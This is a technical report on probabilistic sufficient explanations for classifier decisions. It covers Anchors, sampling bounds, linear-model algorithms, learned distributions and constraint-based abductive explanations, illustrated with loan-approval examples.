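Subercaseaux and colleagues build a similar tolerance into the definition of the explanation. They accept a set if it is a smallest explanation at some threshold δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε, for a small ε. To justify this, they give the example of a bank customer who wants to know why the bank rejected a loan application and asks for an explanation that holds for 95 per cent of matching applicants. The customer would hardly care if it held for 94.9997 per cent, but would care more about having to read extra conditions.

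Suppose δ is 0.95 and the bank accepts a deviation of 0.02. To keep the explanation short, it can aim for a threshold of 0.94 with a tolerance of 0.01 either way. The resulting explanation has a precision of at least 0.93 and no more features than the smallest explanation at 0.95. But if the bank has promised 95 per cent, falling short could mislead the customer and cause legal trouble. It can then aim for 0.96 with the same tolerance, which guarantees a precision of at least 0.95 but may give a longer explanation.

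### The algorithm for linear models

For linear models with yes/no features, this relaxed problem has an efficient solution:

1. Draw δ* at random from the range between δ − ε and δ + ε.
2. Give each feature i the score s_i = w_i (2x_i − 1)(2L(x) − 1), where w_i is its weight, x_i is its value in the instance (0 or 1) and L(x) is the predicted class.
3. Sort the features from the highest score to the lowest.
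4. Find the smallest k for which the top k features have a precision of at least δ*, estimating each precision from random completions.

Each bracket in the formula equals 1 or −1. The score is positive if the feature's value supports the predicted class and negative if it works against that class. Changing the feature's value takes s_i points away from the predicted class.

Subercaseaux and colleagues work through a model with weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1) and a pass mark of 5. The instance (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a total of 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so it is in class 1. The scores of the five features are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Adding features in order of score gives these precisions:

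| Fixed features | Score of the last one added | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 1/4 |
| {1} | 5 | 1/2 |
| {1, 3} | 3 | 7/8 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 2 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | −1 | 1 |
| all five | −1 | 1 |

If δ* is 0.85, the answer is {1, 3}. If it is 0.90, the answer is {1, 3, 4}, which is also the abductive explanation. The next best pair after {1, 3} is {1, 4}, which reaches 5/8, and the worst is {2, 5}, which reaches 1/8.

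Precision never falls along the sorted list, so the program doesn't have to try every length. It tests the middle of the list, discards half and repeats, which takes about nine estimates for 500 features. The random draw in step 1 makes it unlikely that any of these precisions is too close to δ* for sampling to separate them. But when δ is close to a step in the table, two identical applicants could receive different explanations because of the draw. With δ = 0.87 and ε = 0.02, a draw of up to 0.875 gives two features and a higher one gives three.

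The running time is roughly proportional to d / (ε²γ²), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features and γ is the accepted probability of failure. This is efficient in theory, but the constants are large. Subercaseaux and colleagues say that the computation is already heavy for 500 features with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, where their formula requires more than 100 million random completions per estimate. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) still describes this algorithm as the main positive result for explanations that are sets of features. Decision trees and neural networks have no comparable algorithm, because even approximating the size of their smallest explanations is hard.

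### Why the order works, and when it fails

Fixing the k features with the highest scores gives the highest precision of any set of k features. To see why, suppose a set fixes feature i and leaves free a feature j with a higher score. For any given values of the other free features, let M be the predicted class's lead over the pass mark when i and j both have their values from the instance. With i fixed and j free, the lead is M or M − s_j, each with probability 1/2. With j fixed and i free, it is M or M − s_i, again with probability 1/2 each. Since s_i is smaller than s_j, the swap can't reduce the lead in either case, so it can't lower the precision. Repeated swaps turn any set of k features into the top k.

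Features with negative scores come last in the order. Once only these features are free, any change to them helps the predicted class, so the precision is already 1.

The swap works because, under the uniform distribution, i and j are equally likely to differ from the instance. For instances that mix zeros and ones, the argument does not extend to all distributions in which every feature equals 1 with the same probability, contrary to a remark by Subercaseaux and colleagues. Suppose a lender gives 3 points for a bank account, deducts 2 for a card balance and approves anyone with at least 3 points. Nine in ten applicants have an account and, independently, nine in ten have a balance. An applicant with an account and no balance gets the loan. The account has a score of 3 and the lack of a balance a score of 2, so the algorithm fixes the account first. Only one in ten applicants with an account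 has no balance, so the precision is 0.1. Fixing the lack of a balance first would have given 0.9, because nine in ten applicants without a balance have an account.

Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists when each feature has its own probability. Their algorithm also doesn't yet handle numerical features or features with more than two values.

### Which exceptions, and whose threshold

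Precision measures how common the exceptions are but doesn't describe them. In the 20-question example, the refused applicants are exactly those who differ from the approved applicant in one answer. Someone told that nearly everyone gets the loan would not learn that the approved applicant would be refused if any single answer changed.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* describes an approved loan for which six conditions, including income, debt ratio, citizenship and time in employment, might be needed to guarantee the approval. Using only the conditions on income and debt ratio leaves exceptions in 2 per cent of cases, which the paper treats as rare edge cases. Those exceptions could all be non-citizens, and the short explanation would not reveal this because it omits citizenship.

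The usual reply is to report the precision achieved as well as the threshold. This is worth doing, since the vote explanations averaged a precision of 0.998 at a threshold of 0.90, but it doesn't identify the exceptions. With access to the model, a program can often find exceptions as well as count them, so a better reply is to describe them. The radio explanation, for example, could add "unless the listener likes all five stations". This works when the exceptions are few or alike, but describing many varied exceptions may take as many words as listing the features left out.

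The choice of δ is also arbitrary. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that a small rise in δ can multiply the length of the smallest explanation by almost the square root of the number of features. Their construction amounts to a points system in which, for example, one feature is worth 5,000 points, 10,000 others are worth one point each, and the pass mark is 10,000. For an applicant with every feature, the 5,000-point feature alone gives a precision just above 0.50. A precision of 0.90 requires about 130 features, 0.95 requires about 165, and certainty requires 5,001. A defender of abductive explanations can fairly say that a threshold of 1 is the only one that needs no justification.

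Arenas and colleagues would let the recipient of the explanation control the threshold δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues also consider letting an owner set it, but the owner's interests may differ from the recipient's. An owner could lower δ until an embarrassing feature drops out of the explanation, so a threshold that the owner chooses in private deserves less trust than one that the customer can change. Koriche and Bounia instead cap the number of features, but that limit is also arbitrary.

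For linear models under the uniform distribution, nobody has to choose in advance, because the sorted list contains the best set of features of each size. The bank could show the customer the whole sequence. In the five-feature example, the customer would see that one feature gives a probability of 1/2, two give 7/8 and three give certainty, and could decide whether the third is worth reading.

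## The case for a probability estimated by sampling

A rejected loan applicant usually can't inspect the lender's model, and neither can an outside auditor if the lender keeps it secret. But both may be able to submit test applications and see the decisions. This *black-box access* is enough to estimate the precision of a set of features. A program fixes those features, fills in the others at random many times, and counts how often the class stays the same.

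Sampling works for any model that can be queried. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) used it on boosted trees, a network that recognises objects in photographs and a network that translates English into Portuguese. They did not have to encode any of these models for a solver. For one English sentence, they found that the words "This", "is" and "question" were enough for the translation to contain "Esta", the feminine Portuguese word for "this".

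### How many samples one set needs

Let p be the precision of a set, and let p̂ be the share of m independent random completions that keep the class. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

Pr[ |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2 exp( −2mε² ).

To keep the chance of an error larger than ε at or below γ, the program needs m = ln(2/γ) / (2ε²) samples. For an error of at most 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, that is ln(200) / 0.0002, or about 26,500.

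The sample size given by the formula does not depend on the number of features or the size of the model. A set that leaves 200 yes/no features free has more than 10⁶⁰ completions, but a sample of 26,500 is still enough. At a millisecond per query, the estimate takes less than half a minute.

Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many samples, so an error of 0.001 requires about 2.65 million.

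Sampling can prove that a set has no exceptions only if it covers every completion. The lender with 20 questions refuses only 20 of the 1,048,576 possible applicants, and a random sample of 26,500 has about a 60 per cent chance of missing all of them. If a sample of this size contains no exceptions, we can be 99 per cent confident only that they are rarer than about 1 in 5,750. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that ruling out exceptions through queries alone could require exponentially many.

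### Why a search needs more

Hoeffding's inequality covers one set that the program chose before drawing the sample. To find a short explanation, the program has to compare many sets, and the one that looks best may just have had a lucky sample. Suppose 1,000 sets all have a precision of 0.90, and the program draws 100 completions for each. About 58 of the sets will reach 95 out of 100 by chance, and a program looking for a precision of 0.95 would accept any of them.

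One remedy is to require accurate estimates for all the candidates at once. With N candidates, the program divides γ by N, which adds only ln N to the numerator of the formula. There are 5,461,512 ways to choose five features from 60, and each set would need about 104,000 samples instead of 26,500. But each set has its own completions, so testing them all would take more than 500 billion queries.

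It takes much less work to search in any convenient way and then test the final choice on a new sample. The choice doesn't depend on the new sample, so the original bound applies. The test can confirm the explanation's precision, but it can't show that no shorter explanation exists. If the program keeps testing new sets until one passes, the stricter bound applies again.

### How Anchors works

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a search that makes few queries on unpromising sets. The conditions in an anchor can be ranges, such as "credit score at most 649". The anchor's precision must reach the threshold δ with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is the accepted probability of failure. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold to 0.95. Their paper writes τ and δ where this report uses δ and γ, and so does *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the method by reusing and transforming earlier rules.

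The basic version has four steps:

1. Choose a *perturbation distribution*, which determines how to fill in the free features. For tables, the program samples the rest of the row as a whole, using a validation dataset. For text, it replaces free words with similar words of the same part of speech. For images, it keeps some patches and pastes another picture over the rest.
2. Start with a rule that has no conditions. Form a candidate for each condition that the rule could add.
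3. Sample completions of the candidates until one very probably has the highest precision, or comes within a small tolerance of it.
4. Keep sampling this candidate until it is clear whether its precision reaches the threshold. If so, return it. If not, extend it in the same way from step 2.

Step 3 is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after the task of finding which of several slot machines pays best in as few plays as possible. Here each candidate is a machine, and each query is a play. The algorithm, KL-LUCB, maintains upper and lower bounds on every candidate's precision. In each round it samples the candidate with the highest estimated precision and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when the first candidate's lower bound exceeds the second's upper bound, to within the tolerance. It therefore uses few queries on clearly inferior candidates. An earlier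 version of the method, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), compared candidates using Hoeffding bounds on the differences in their precision.

In the loan tree, all eight applicants are equally likely, and the program explains the decision for the applicant with debts, a guarantor and enough income. It picks income first because income has the highest precision of the three single conditions, at 3/4. It then compares the pair of income and debts, which has a precision of 1/2, with the pair of income and guarantor, which has a precision of 1. It picks the second pair and stops, and in this case the result is the abductive explanation.

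Choosing only the best candidate each time is a greedy search, which can't undo an early mistake. The full method uses *beam search*, which keeps several of the best candidates at each length. If it finds more than one anchor, it chooses the one with the largest *coverage*, the share of inputs that meet all the anchor's conditions. The anchor for the loan covers a quarter of the possible applicants. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that the default software for text minimises anchor length instead, because shorter anchors tend to cover more inputs.

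### An exact audit of Anchors

Izza and colleagues checked how precise Anchors explanations are. They ran Anchors with its default precision target of 95 per cent on decision trees for seven datasets, explaining up to 500 instances of each. They ran it once with samples based on the training data and once with uniform samples. Because a program can count the completions of a tree exactly, they could compare the target with the true precision under the uniform distribution.

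| Dataset | Training data: precision | Features | Uniform samples: precision | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 76.8% | 7.0 | 93.7% | 10.0 |
| dermatology | 32.9% | 4.8 | 87.2% | 13.1 |
| kr-vs-kp (chess) | 69.4% | 7.9 | 97.3% | 3.6 |
| letter | 71.3% | 13.2 | 66.3% | 13.7 |
| soybean | 33.6% | 8.6 | 75.0% | 19.2 |
| spambase | 63.3% | 6.3 | 65.3% | 28.0 |
| texture | 32.2% | 16.5 | 31.6% | 17.5 |

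When Anchors samples from the training data, its precision target applies to inputs that resemble that data. The audit instead gives equal weight to every combination of feature values, including combinations that may never occur. An explanation can therefore be reliable for real patients and still have a precision of 0.33 over all combinations, so the low figures for training data do not show that Anchors missed its target. The difference in weighting probably accounts for most of the shortfall on adult, dermatology and chess, where precision rose sharply once Anchors sampled uniformly.

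It can't account for the results on letter, spambase and texture, which stayed far below the target even with uniform samples. Bad luck in sampling can't either, because if nine in ten explanations had reached 0.95 and the rest had a precision of zero, the average would still be 85.5 per cent. Izza and colleagues note that the Anchors software can generate samples from outside the distribution it receives, which may be one cause. Another possible cause is that an anchor may specify a range of values, while the audit fixes the instance's exact value. A condition that works for most of a range can fail at a particular point in it. The audit does not separate these causes.

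Sampling was also sometimes slow. With uniform samples, an explanation took about two seconds on adult but almost 14 minutes on spambase, where some explanations used all 57 features. On texture, more than 80 per cent of the features in the explanations were absent from the instance's path through the tree. The path averaged only 6.6 tests, and fixing its features guarantees a precision of 1. Exact tree explainers in the same audit met the 95 per cent target on every dataset, usually with fewer features than Anchors. Someone who has the tree therefore has little reason to use Anchors, but reading the path is impossible with only black-box access.

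### A guarantee for most instances

Anchors also has no guarantee on the length of its explanations. Blanc and colleagues show this with a classifier that returns one class if exactly one of two features is "yes", and the other class otherwise. These two features fully explain every decision. But fixing only one of them leaves the precision at 1/2, as fixing an irrelevant feature does, so a greedy search has no basis for choosing a relevant feature. With 62 features and ties broken at random, it would add 20 irrelevant features on average before picking a relevant one. Blanc and colleagues say that similar classifiers also make beam search fail.

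One algorithm selects features by *noise sensitivity*, the chance that the class changes when each feature has a small probability of getting a new random value. In the two-feature example, the noise sensitivity is 0.095 if each feature has a 0.1 probability of getting a new value. Fixing either relevant feature lowers it to 0.05, and fixing an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged. The algorithm can therefore identify a relevant feature even when fixing it does not change precision.

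Blanc and colleagues prove that this leads to good explanations by using a decision tree that imitates the classifier. Suppose the tree and the classifier disagree on 0.25 per cent of all inputs. Then at most one instance in 20 can land in a leaf where they disagree on more than 5 per cent of that leaf's inputs, because otherwise the overall disagreement would be higher. For almost all other instances, the features on the path to the leaf have a precision of at least 0.95.

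Such a tree may be too large to build, since a full tree that tests 30 features on each path has more than a billion leaves. The algorithm constructs only the path that the instance follows, using queries to choose the next feature at each step. It then samples completions of the resulting set of features and returns the set only if it passes the precision test.

The algorithm is guaranteed to succeed for all but a chosen fraction of instances, if they come from the uniform distribution and all features are yes/no. It could still fail for an individual applicant. However, because of the final test, a failure will probably produce no explanation, which is better than a false one.

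The length of the explanation depends on the accepted error rates and on the average size of the smallest abductive explanation over all inputs, but not on the total number of features. This is an important theoretical result because, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can come close to the smallest explanation for every instance. However, the limit on length given by the proof is too large to be useful in practice. For the two-feature classifier, with both error rates at 10 per cent, it exceeds 10⁵⁸ features, ignoring constant factors.

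### Fixing the length instead of the threshold

*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) caps the number of features at k and looks for the most precise set, as Koriche and Bounia do, but uses only black-box access to the classifier.

To avoid drawing separate completions for each set, the method turns each one into a rule for the whole input space. The rule gives the instance's class to every input that matches the fixed features, and the other class to every input that doesn't. The program draws one sample of inputs, queries the model for their classes, and has a constraint solver find the rule with the fewest mistakes. The number of samples it needs to compare all the rules is

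m ≥ (2/ε²) ( k ln d + ln(2/γ) ),

where d is the number of features. For five features out of 60, with the same error of 0.01 and 99 per cent confidence as before, this comes to about 515,000 queries instead of more than 500 billion.

The saving has a drawback, because a rule that makes few mistakes is not necessarily a precise explanation. For the approved applicant in the loan example, the rule "income and a guarantor" makes one mistake among the eight applicants, by refusing someone with enough income, no debts and no guarantor, whom the tree approves. The rule "income" also makes one mistake, by approving someone with debts and no guarantor. The solver therefore ranks the two rules equally, although the first has a precision of 1 and the second 3/4.

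Koriche and colleagues state a guarantee that holds on average over random instances, and they acknowledge that it can fail for a particular one. Even the average guarantee deserves some caution, because the proof treats the rule as fixed while the instance varies, but the method builds a new rule for each instance. Blanc and colleagues avoid this problem because all their instances share the same tree.

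In experiments on neural networks for 25 datasets, the method with k = 5 had a lower error (1 minus the precision) than Anchors on every dataset. Its error was below 0.20 on 20 datasets and below 0.10 on nine. Two details weaken the comparison. Anchors sometimes produced a rule for a different class from the one the model chose, which Koriche and colleagues give as the reason for its poorest results, such as an error of 0.97 on credit approval. And on 15 datasets, the solver's average time was its full 60-second limit, so it often returned the best rule it had found so far, whereas the guarantee assumes the best possible rule. Anchors took less than a second.

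### Adding weights to the features

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, by Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), extends a study that won a best paper award at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The paper keeps the limit of k features but gives each one a weight, so an explanation can also cover numerical predictions. For example, a customer charged 8 per cent interest on a loan might learn that a low debt ratio lowered the rate by 3 percentage points and a short credit history raised it by 11.

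The contributions in this example add up to exactly 8. The paper requires this and calls it *anchoring*, a term unrelated to the Anchors method. In symbols, w · x = f(x), where w holds the weights and x the instance's features, coded as 1 or −1. A classifier's two classes are also coded as 1 and −1, and the contributions must add up to the predicted class.

The *relevance error* of a classifier's explanation is calculated over the inputs with the same weighted total as the instance. It is the share of these inputs that get a different class. They include all the completions, and sometimes other inputs. For instance, if two features contribute 0.4 and −0.4, changing both leaves the total the same. When no changes cancel out, the relevance error is 1 minus the precision.

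Each choice of weights selects its own group of inputs, so comparing relevance errors directly has the same difficulty as comparing many sets. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran therefore minimise the *fidelity error*, which is a quarter of the average squared difference between the weighted total and the model's output over all sampled inputs. The same sample can be used for every choice of weights.

They connect the two errors through a distribution in which each feature independently keeps the instance's value with probability 1 / (1 + e^−σ). At σ = 0 this is the uniform distribution, and a larger σ keeps the samples closer to the instance. For any anchored explanation with at most k features,

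relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × fidelity error.

Every input in the group has the same weighted total as the instance, and anchoring makes that total equal to f(x), so the two errors are equal within the group. The group's error multiplied by the group's probability can't exceed the error over all inputs. That probability is at least (1 + e^−σ)^−k, the chance that a random input keeps the instance's values on all k features.

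With k = 5, the factor is 32 at σ = 0 and about 1.3 at σ = 3, so a fidelity error of 0.02 limits the relevance error to 0.64 and about 0.026, respectively. The tighter guarantee covers a much smaller region, because at σ = 3 each feature changes with probability below 5 per cent. Unlike the guarantee of Blanc and colleagues, it applies to each individual instance.

### Two algorithms, and a comparison with LIME and MAPLE

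The first algorithm uses *mixed integer programming*, in which a solver chooses both the features and their weights. Given enough time, it finds the lowest possible fidelity error on the sample. The second, *iterative hard thresholding*, starts with a constant and no features. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error and then replaces them with the closest weights that use at most k features and satisfy the anchoring condition.

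Koriche, Lagniez and Tran tested the solver and thresholding on small neural networks for 16 datasets, with ten instances each, k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples. With a limit of 120 seconds, the solver proved its answer optimal for every instance on datasets with up to 69 yes/no features, but for only two of the 60 instances on datasets with 149 or more. Thresholding took at most 0.15 seconds on average for each dataset, although it ran on a graphics processor and the solver did not. At these settings, the proven upper bound on thresholding's fidelity error is more than 500 times the optimum, but its average error in the tests was at most 6 per cent above the solver's.

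They compared these algorithms with two established methods that also fit a weighted sum near the instance. LIME gives more weight to samples closer to the instance, while MAPLE uses a random forest to determine which samples are similar. LIME was limited to five features but failed to meet the anchoring condition in all 160 cases. MAPLE failed to meet it in 84 per cent and has no limit on the number of features, averaging 598 on the largest dataset. They therefore left MAPLE out of the comparison of relevance errors.

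| Dataset | Fidelity error: solver | LIME | Relevance error: solver | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Musk | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.133 |

LIME often had the lower fidelity error because it can choose weights that violate the anchoring condition, but its relevance error was higher than the solver's on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. Taking more samples did not help LIME. On the four datasets where the team varied the sample size, LIME with 100,000 samples still had a higher relevance error than either new algorithm with 100.

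Results for single datasets are uncertain because each comes from only ten instances, whose errors varied widely. The consistency across datasets is better evidence and supports anchoring as a requirement, but the formal guarantee added little for these classifiers. At σ = 1 the factor is about 4.8, so the fidelity error of 0.107 on Credit Approval guarantees only that the relevance error is at most about 0.51, when the measured value was 0.007. On Nomao the limit is above 1, so it doesn't exclude any possible error.

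The paper does not compare its explanations with those of Anchors, because Anchors returns a set of conditions without weights. It also does not settle whether people find weights easier to use than a plain list. Ribeiro and colleagues, who had earlier created LIME, moved from weights to rules partly because a weighted sum requires mental arithmetic and doesn't make clear which other cases it applies to.

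## Which inputs the probability should range over

Precision is a share of completions, so it depends on how common each completion is. In the loan tree, "the income sufficed" has one exception, an applicant with enough income who has debts and no guarantor. If the four combinations of debts and guarantor are equally common among applicants with enough income, the precision is 0.75. If nine in ten of these applicants have debts and, independently, one in ten has a guarantor, the exception covers 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of them, and the precision falls to 0.19. If the lender accepts applications from people with debts only when they have a guarantor, the exception never occurs and the precision is 1.

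At a threshold of 0.75, the explanation passes in the first and third cases and fails in the second, although the model and the decision are the same in all three. A stated precision therefore means little unless we know which applicants it was calculated over.

### What each distribution assumes

The table adds three more distributions, with invented numbers, for the approved applicant who has enough income, debts and a guarantor.

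| Distribution | Assumption about applicants with enough income | Precision of {income} |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | every combination of debts and guarantor is equally common | 0.75 |
| Product | 90% have debts and 10% have a guarantor, independently | 0.19 |
| Empirical | 6 of the 40 in the lender's files have debts and no guarantor | 0.85 |
| Local | at most one feature differs from the approved applicant | 0.67 |
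| Learned | a model fitted to data describes two groups with different habits | 0.91 |
| Constrained | nobody with debts can apply without a guarantor | 1 |

The uniform distribution needs no data and makes counting easy, but it depends on how someone coded the features, so it is less neutral than it looks. Suppose the form records the guarantor as "none", "relative", "employer" or "friend" instead of yes or no. "None" now has a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the precision of {income} rises from 0.75 to 0.875, although neither the applicants nor the lender's policy has changed. The uniform distribution also gives weight to inputs that can't exist. Marques-Silva gives the example of an animal classifier whose possible inputs include elephants with wings.

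A product distribution uses the real frequency of each feature but treats the features as independent. It can be badly wrong when they are related, for example when people with debts usually bring a guarantor.

An empirical distribution uses the rows of a dataset, which preserves such links. Bassan and colleagues describe it as a practical substitute for the true distribution, which is often too hard to model. But few rows match a long list of conditions. With 10,000 rows and features that behave like coin tosses, fixing 14 features leaves on average less than one matching row besides the instance itself. The set of fixed features then often has a precision of 1 only because no other applicant in the dataset matches on all of them.

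Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that a short explanation can also have exceptions that are missing from a dataset. Their classifier returns class 1 if features 1 and 2 are both "yes", or if features 3 and 4 are both "yes". In a sample of six inputs, feature 2 happens to be "yes" whenever feature 1 is. The explanation "feature 1 is yes" therefore has no exceptions in the sample, but it does have exceptions in the full input space.

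Computing explanations from a dataset also removes the guarantee that no input fits the reasons for opposite decisions. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that classifies a mouse as a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle as not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, but a dataset without a platypus doesn't reveal the conflict.

Local distributions include only inputs close to the instance. Boumazouza and colleagues limit how much each pixel can change, and Marques-Silva also defines a version that limits how many features can change. But closeness is a poor guide to whether an input is realistic. Changing one feature of a 25-year-old applicant can produce a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job, while many real applicants differ from the original applicant in almost every feature.

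### Learning how features go together

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, argue that the probability should range over the inputs a classifier is likely to receive, because what it learned in training may not carry over to unrealistic inputs, and explainers that sample such inputs can be fooled. For instance, a lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves fairly on combinations of features that no real applicant has. An explainer that samples mostly those combinations would miss the discrimination.

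They learn the distribution from data as a *probabilistic circuit*, a network of multiplications and weighted averages. The circuit starts with probabilities for single features. A multiplication combines distributions over separate features as if those features were independent. A weighted average mixes several distributions over the same features, which lets the circuit represent dependence between them.

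The 0.91 in the table comes from a circuit with a single weighted average. It describes two groups of equal size. In one group, nine in ten people have debts and nine in ten have a guarantor. In the other, one in ten has debts and one in ten has a guarantor. Half of each group has enough income, and the features are independent within a group. To find the probability of the exception (enough income, debts, no guarantor), the program multiplies within each group and averages the results:

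½ × (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.045.

It finds the probability of enough income alone by repeating the calculation with the factors for debts and guarantor set to 1, which gives 0.5. The exceptions therefore make up 0.045 / 0.5 = 9 per cent of applicants with enough income. Across both groups, half the applicants have debts and half have a guarantor, so a product distribution with the same frequencies would give a precision of 0.75.

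Large circuits work the same way. Setting a free feature's factors to 1 accounts for all its possible values, so the program computes the probability of any partial description in one pass through the circuit, without listing completions.

### Precision or expected prediction

Wang and colleagues consider two measures of how well a set of features explains a decision. One is the same-decision probability, which is precision under the learned distribution. The other is the *expected prediction*, the average score the classifier gives to the completions. They prefer the second, partly because, unlike precision, it reflects the classifier's confidence.

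The expected prediction is also much easier to compute than precision. Boosted trees add up one number per tree, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the program can average each tree separately. Within a tree, it multiplies the number at each leaf by the probability of the path to that leaf, which it gets from the circuit. Precision can't be computed tree by tree, because whether the total is above the cut-off depends on all the trees together. Computing precision is NP-hard even if the classifier and the distribution are both naive Bayes models.

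A high expected prediction still guarantees a minimum precision. Let T be the cut-off and U an upper bound on the score of any completion. Completions that keep the class score at most U, and the others score less than T. If the precision is p, the expected prediction EP is therefore at most pU + (1 − p)T, and so

p ≥ (EP − T) / (U − T).

With a cut-off of 0.5, an upper bound of 1 and an expected prediction of 0.9, the precision is at least 0.8.

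The user sets a maximum number of features, k. Like Anchors, the program uses beam search, but it ranks the candidates by expected prediction. It breaks ties in favour of the set of values that is most common in the learned distribution. This also favours shorter explanations, because adding a value to a set never makes the set more common.

### What the learned distribution changed

Wang and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees that distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s. They estimated each explanation's precision by drawing 10,000 completions from the circuit, then averaged the results over 50 images. Anchors, with a target precision of 0.95, averaged 0.66. Wang and colleagues' explanations averaged 0.86 with the same number of pixels as Anchors and 0.99 with ten pixels.

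The comparison gives their method an advantage, because the circuit that guided its search also generated the completions used to estimate precision. Anchors may have met its precision target under its own sampling distribution. The proven lower bound on precision was high only for some of the larger explanations, so the precision figures for short ones depend on sampling.

They also compared their explanations with abductive ones on the adult dataset, where the task is to predict income. They reduced the data to 11 features so that an exhaustive search for the smallest abductive explanations would be feasible.

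| Explanation | Average number of features | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest abductive | 4.3 | 1.00 |
| Anchors | 2.0 | 0.98 |
| Wang and colleagues, k = 1 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues, k = 2 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues, k = 3 | 3.0 | 0.98 |

Accepting a precision of 0.95 more than halved the length of the explanations. But on this dataset Anchors did at least as well as the new method, so the learned distribution had no visible benefit. All these figures are reliable only if the circuit describes the data accurately.

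### Keeping the word "every"

We can exclude impossible inputs and still allow no exceptions, by requiring the class to stay the same for every completion that could occur. For example, if nobody with debts can apply without a guarantor, every possible applicant with enough income gets the loan. The abductive explanation of the approval then shrinks from {income, guarantor} to {income}.

In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. In practice, they count every impossible input as belonging to the class they want to explain, so none can be a counterexample to an explanation. Counting them as the opposite class would produce the longest explanations, because the fixed features would then have to rule out every impossible input.

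They illustrate the difference with a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. Its yes/no variables encode categories such as age group, and every patient belongs to exactly one age group. For one patient, the path through the tree has five conditions. The ordinary abductive explanation has four, two of which are that the patient is not in age group 6 and not in age group 7. An explanation that takes the one-group constraint into account can replace these two with the single condition "in age group 1", so it needs only three. When Gorji and Rubin counted impossible patients as the opposite class, the explanation had to give the value of every category variable.

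Constraints never make the shortest explanation longer. If a set of conditions has no exceptions among all inputs, it has none among the possible inputs, so every ordinary abductive explanation contains one that is valid under the constraints. But a shorter explanation may apply to fewer cases. The four-condition explanation also covers patients in age groups 2 to 5, and Gorji and Rubin would report both.

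Constraints are rarely given in advance. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues extract if-then rules from the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". They keep only rules with no exceptions in that data. The table shows the average size of the smallest abductive explanations before and after adding these rules. In the table, a decision list is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the neural networks have binary weights.

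| Dataset | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 7.5 → 3.7 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 7.5 → 3.0 |
| compas | 5.7 → 3.7 | 3.9 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 2.8 |
| lending | 5.3 → 4.3 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 4.4 → 2.5 |
| recidivism | 9.5 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 4.0 |

On the adult and recidivism datasets, the saving is about as large as others have achieved by allowing exceptions. Contrastive explanations became longer because some of the changes they had relied on were impossible. For example, changing someone's marital status to "married" may require changing the relationship feature as well.

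The rules also raised the share of Anchors explanations with no exceptions from between 7 and 24 per cent, depending on the type of model, to between 70 and 74 per cent. Many of the exceptions that formal audits find in Anchors explanations may therefore be inputs that never occur.

This depends on the rules being true. On new data, they held for about 99 per cent of inputs on average, but each dataset produced about 2,000 rules. If each rule fails for just under 1 per cent of new inputs, a new input violates about 18 of them on average. An explanation that relies on a violated rule guarantees nothing for that input.

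Yu and colleagues therefore also identify the rules behind each explanation. Their program drops one rule at a time and restores it only if the explanation fails without it, so that a person can check the few rules that remain. This would also help the loan applicant, because "the income sufficed, given that people with debts can't apply without a guarantor" shows the importance of the guarantor, which "the income sufficed" leaves out.

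### Reasons that the model never used

Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone with a low income and uses no other information, and that everyone with enough income has a bank account. For a refused applicant without an account, "no bank account" is a valid abductive explanation because every possible applicant without an account has a low income, even though the model never uses bank accounts.

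Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous and show that there can be a huge number of them. In one example, the classifier uses only the last feature, and a constraint makes that feature "yes" exactly when at least about half of the others are. With 20 other features, all "yes", any ten of them form an abductive explanation. That gives 184,756 superfluous explanations and one that consists of the feature the classifier uses.

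One proposal is to keep an explanation only if no other valid one covers all the same possible inputs and more. For example, "low income" replaces "no bank account" because it covers everyone without an account as well as low earners who have one. This rule can't choose between two features that always occur together, because their explanations cover the same people. The version of the method that keeps just one explanation may then keep the wrong one.

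The coverage test is also hard to compute. In general, deciding whether a valid explanation passes it is complete for Π2p, the complementary class to Σ2p, which contains questions of the form "for every choice, is there a reply that passes a quick check?" Using only the rows of a dataset makes the test efficient, but it brings back the platypus problem.

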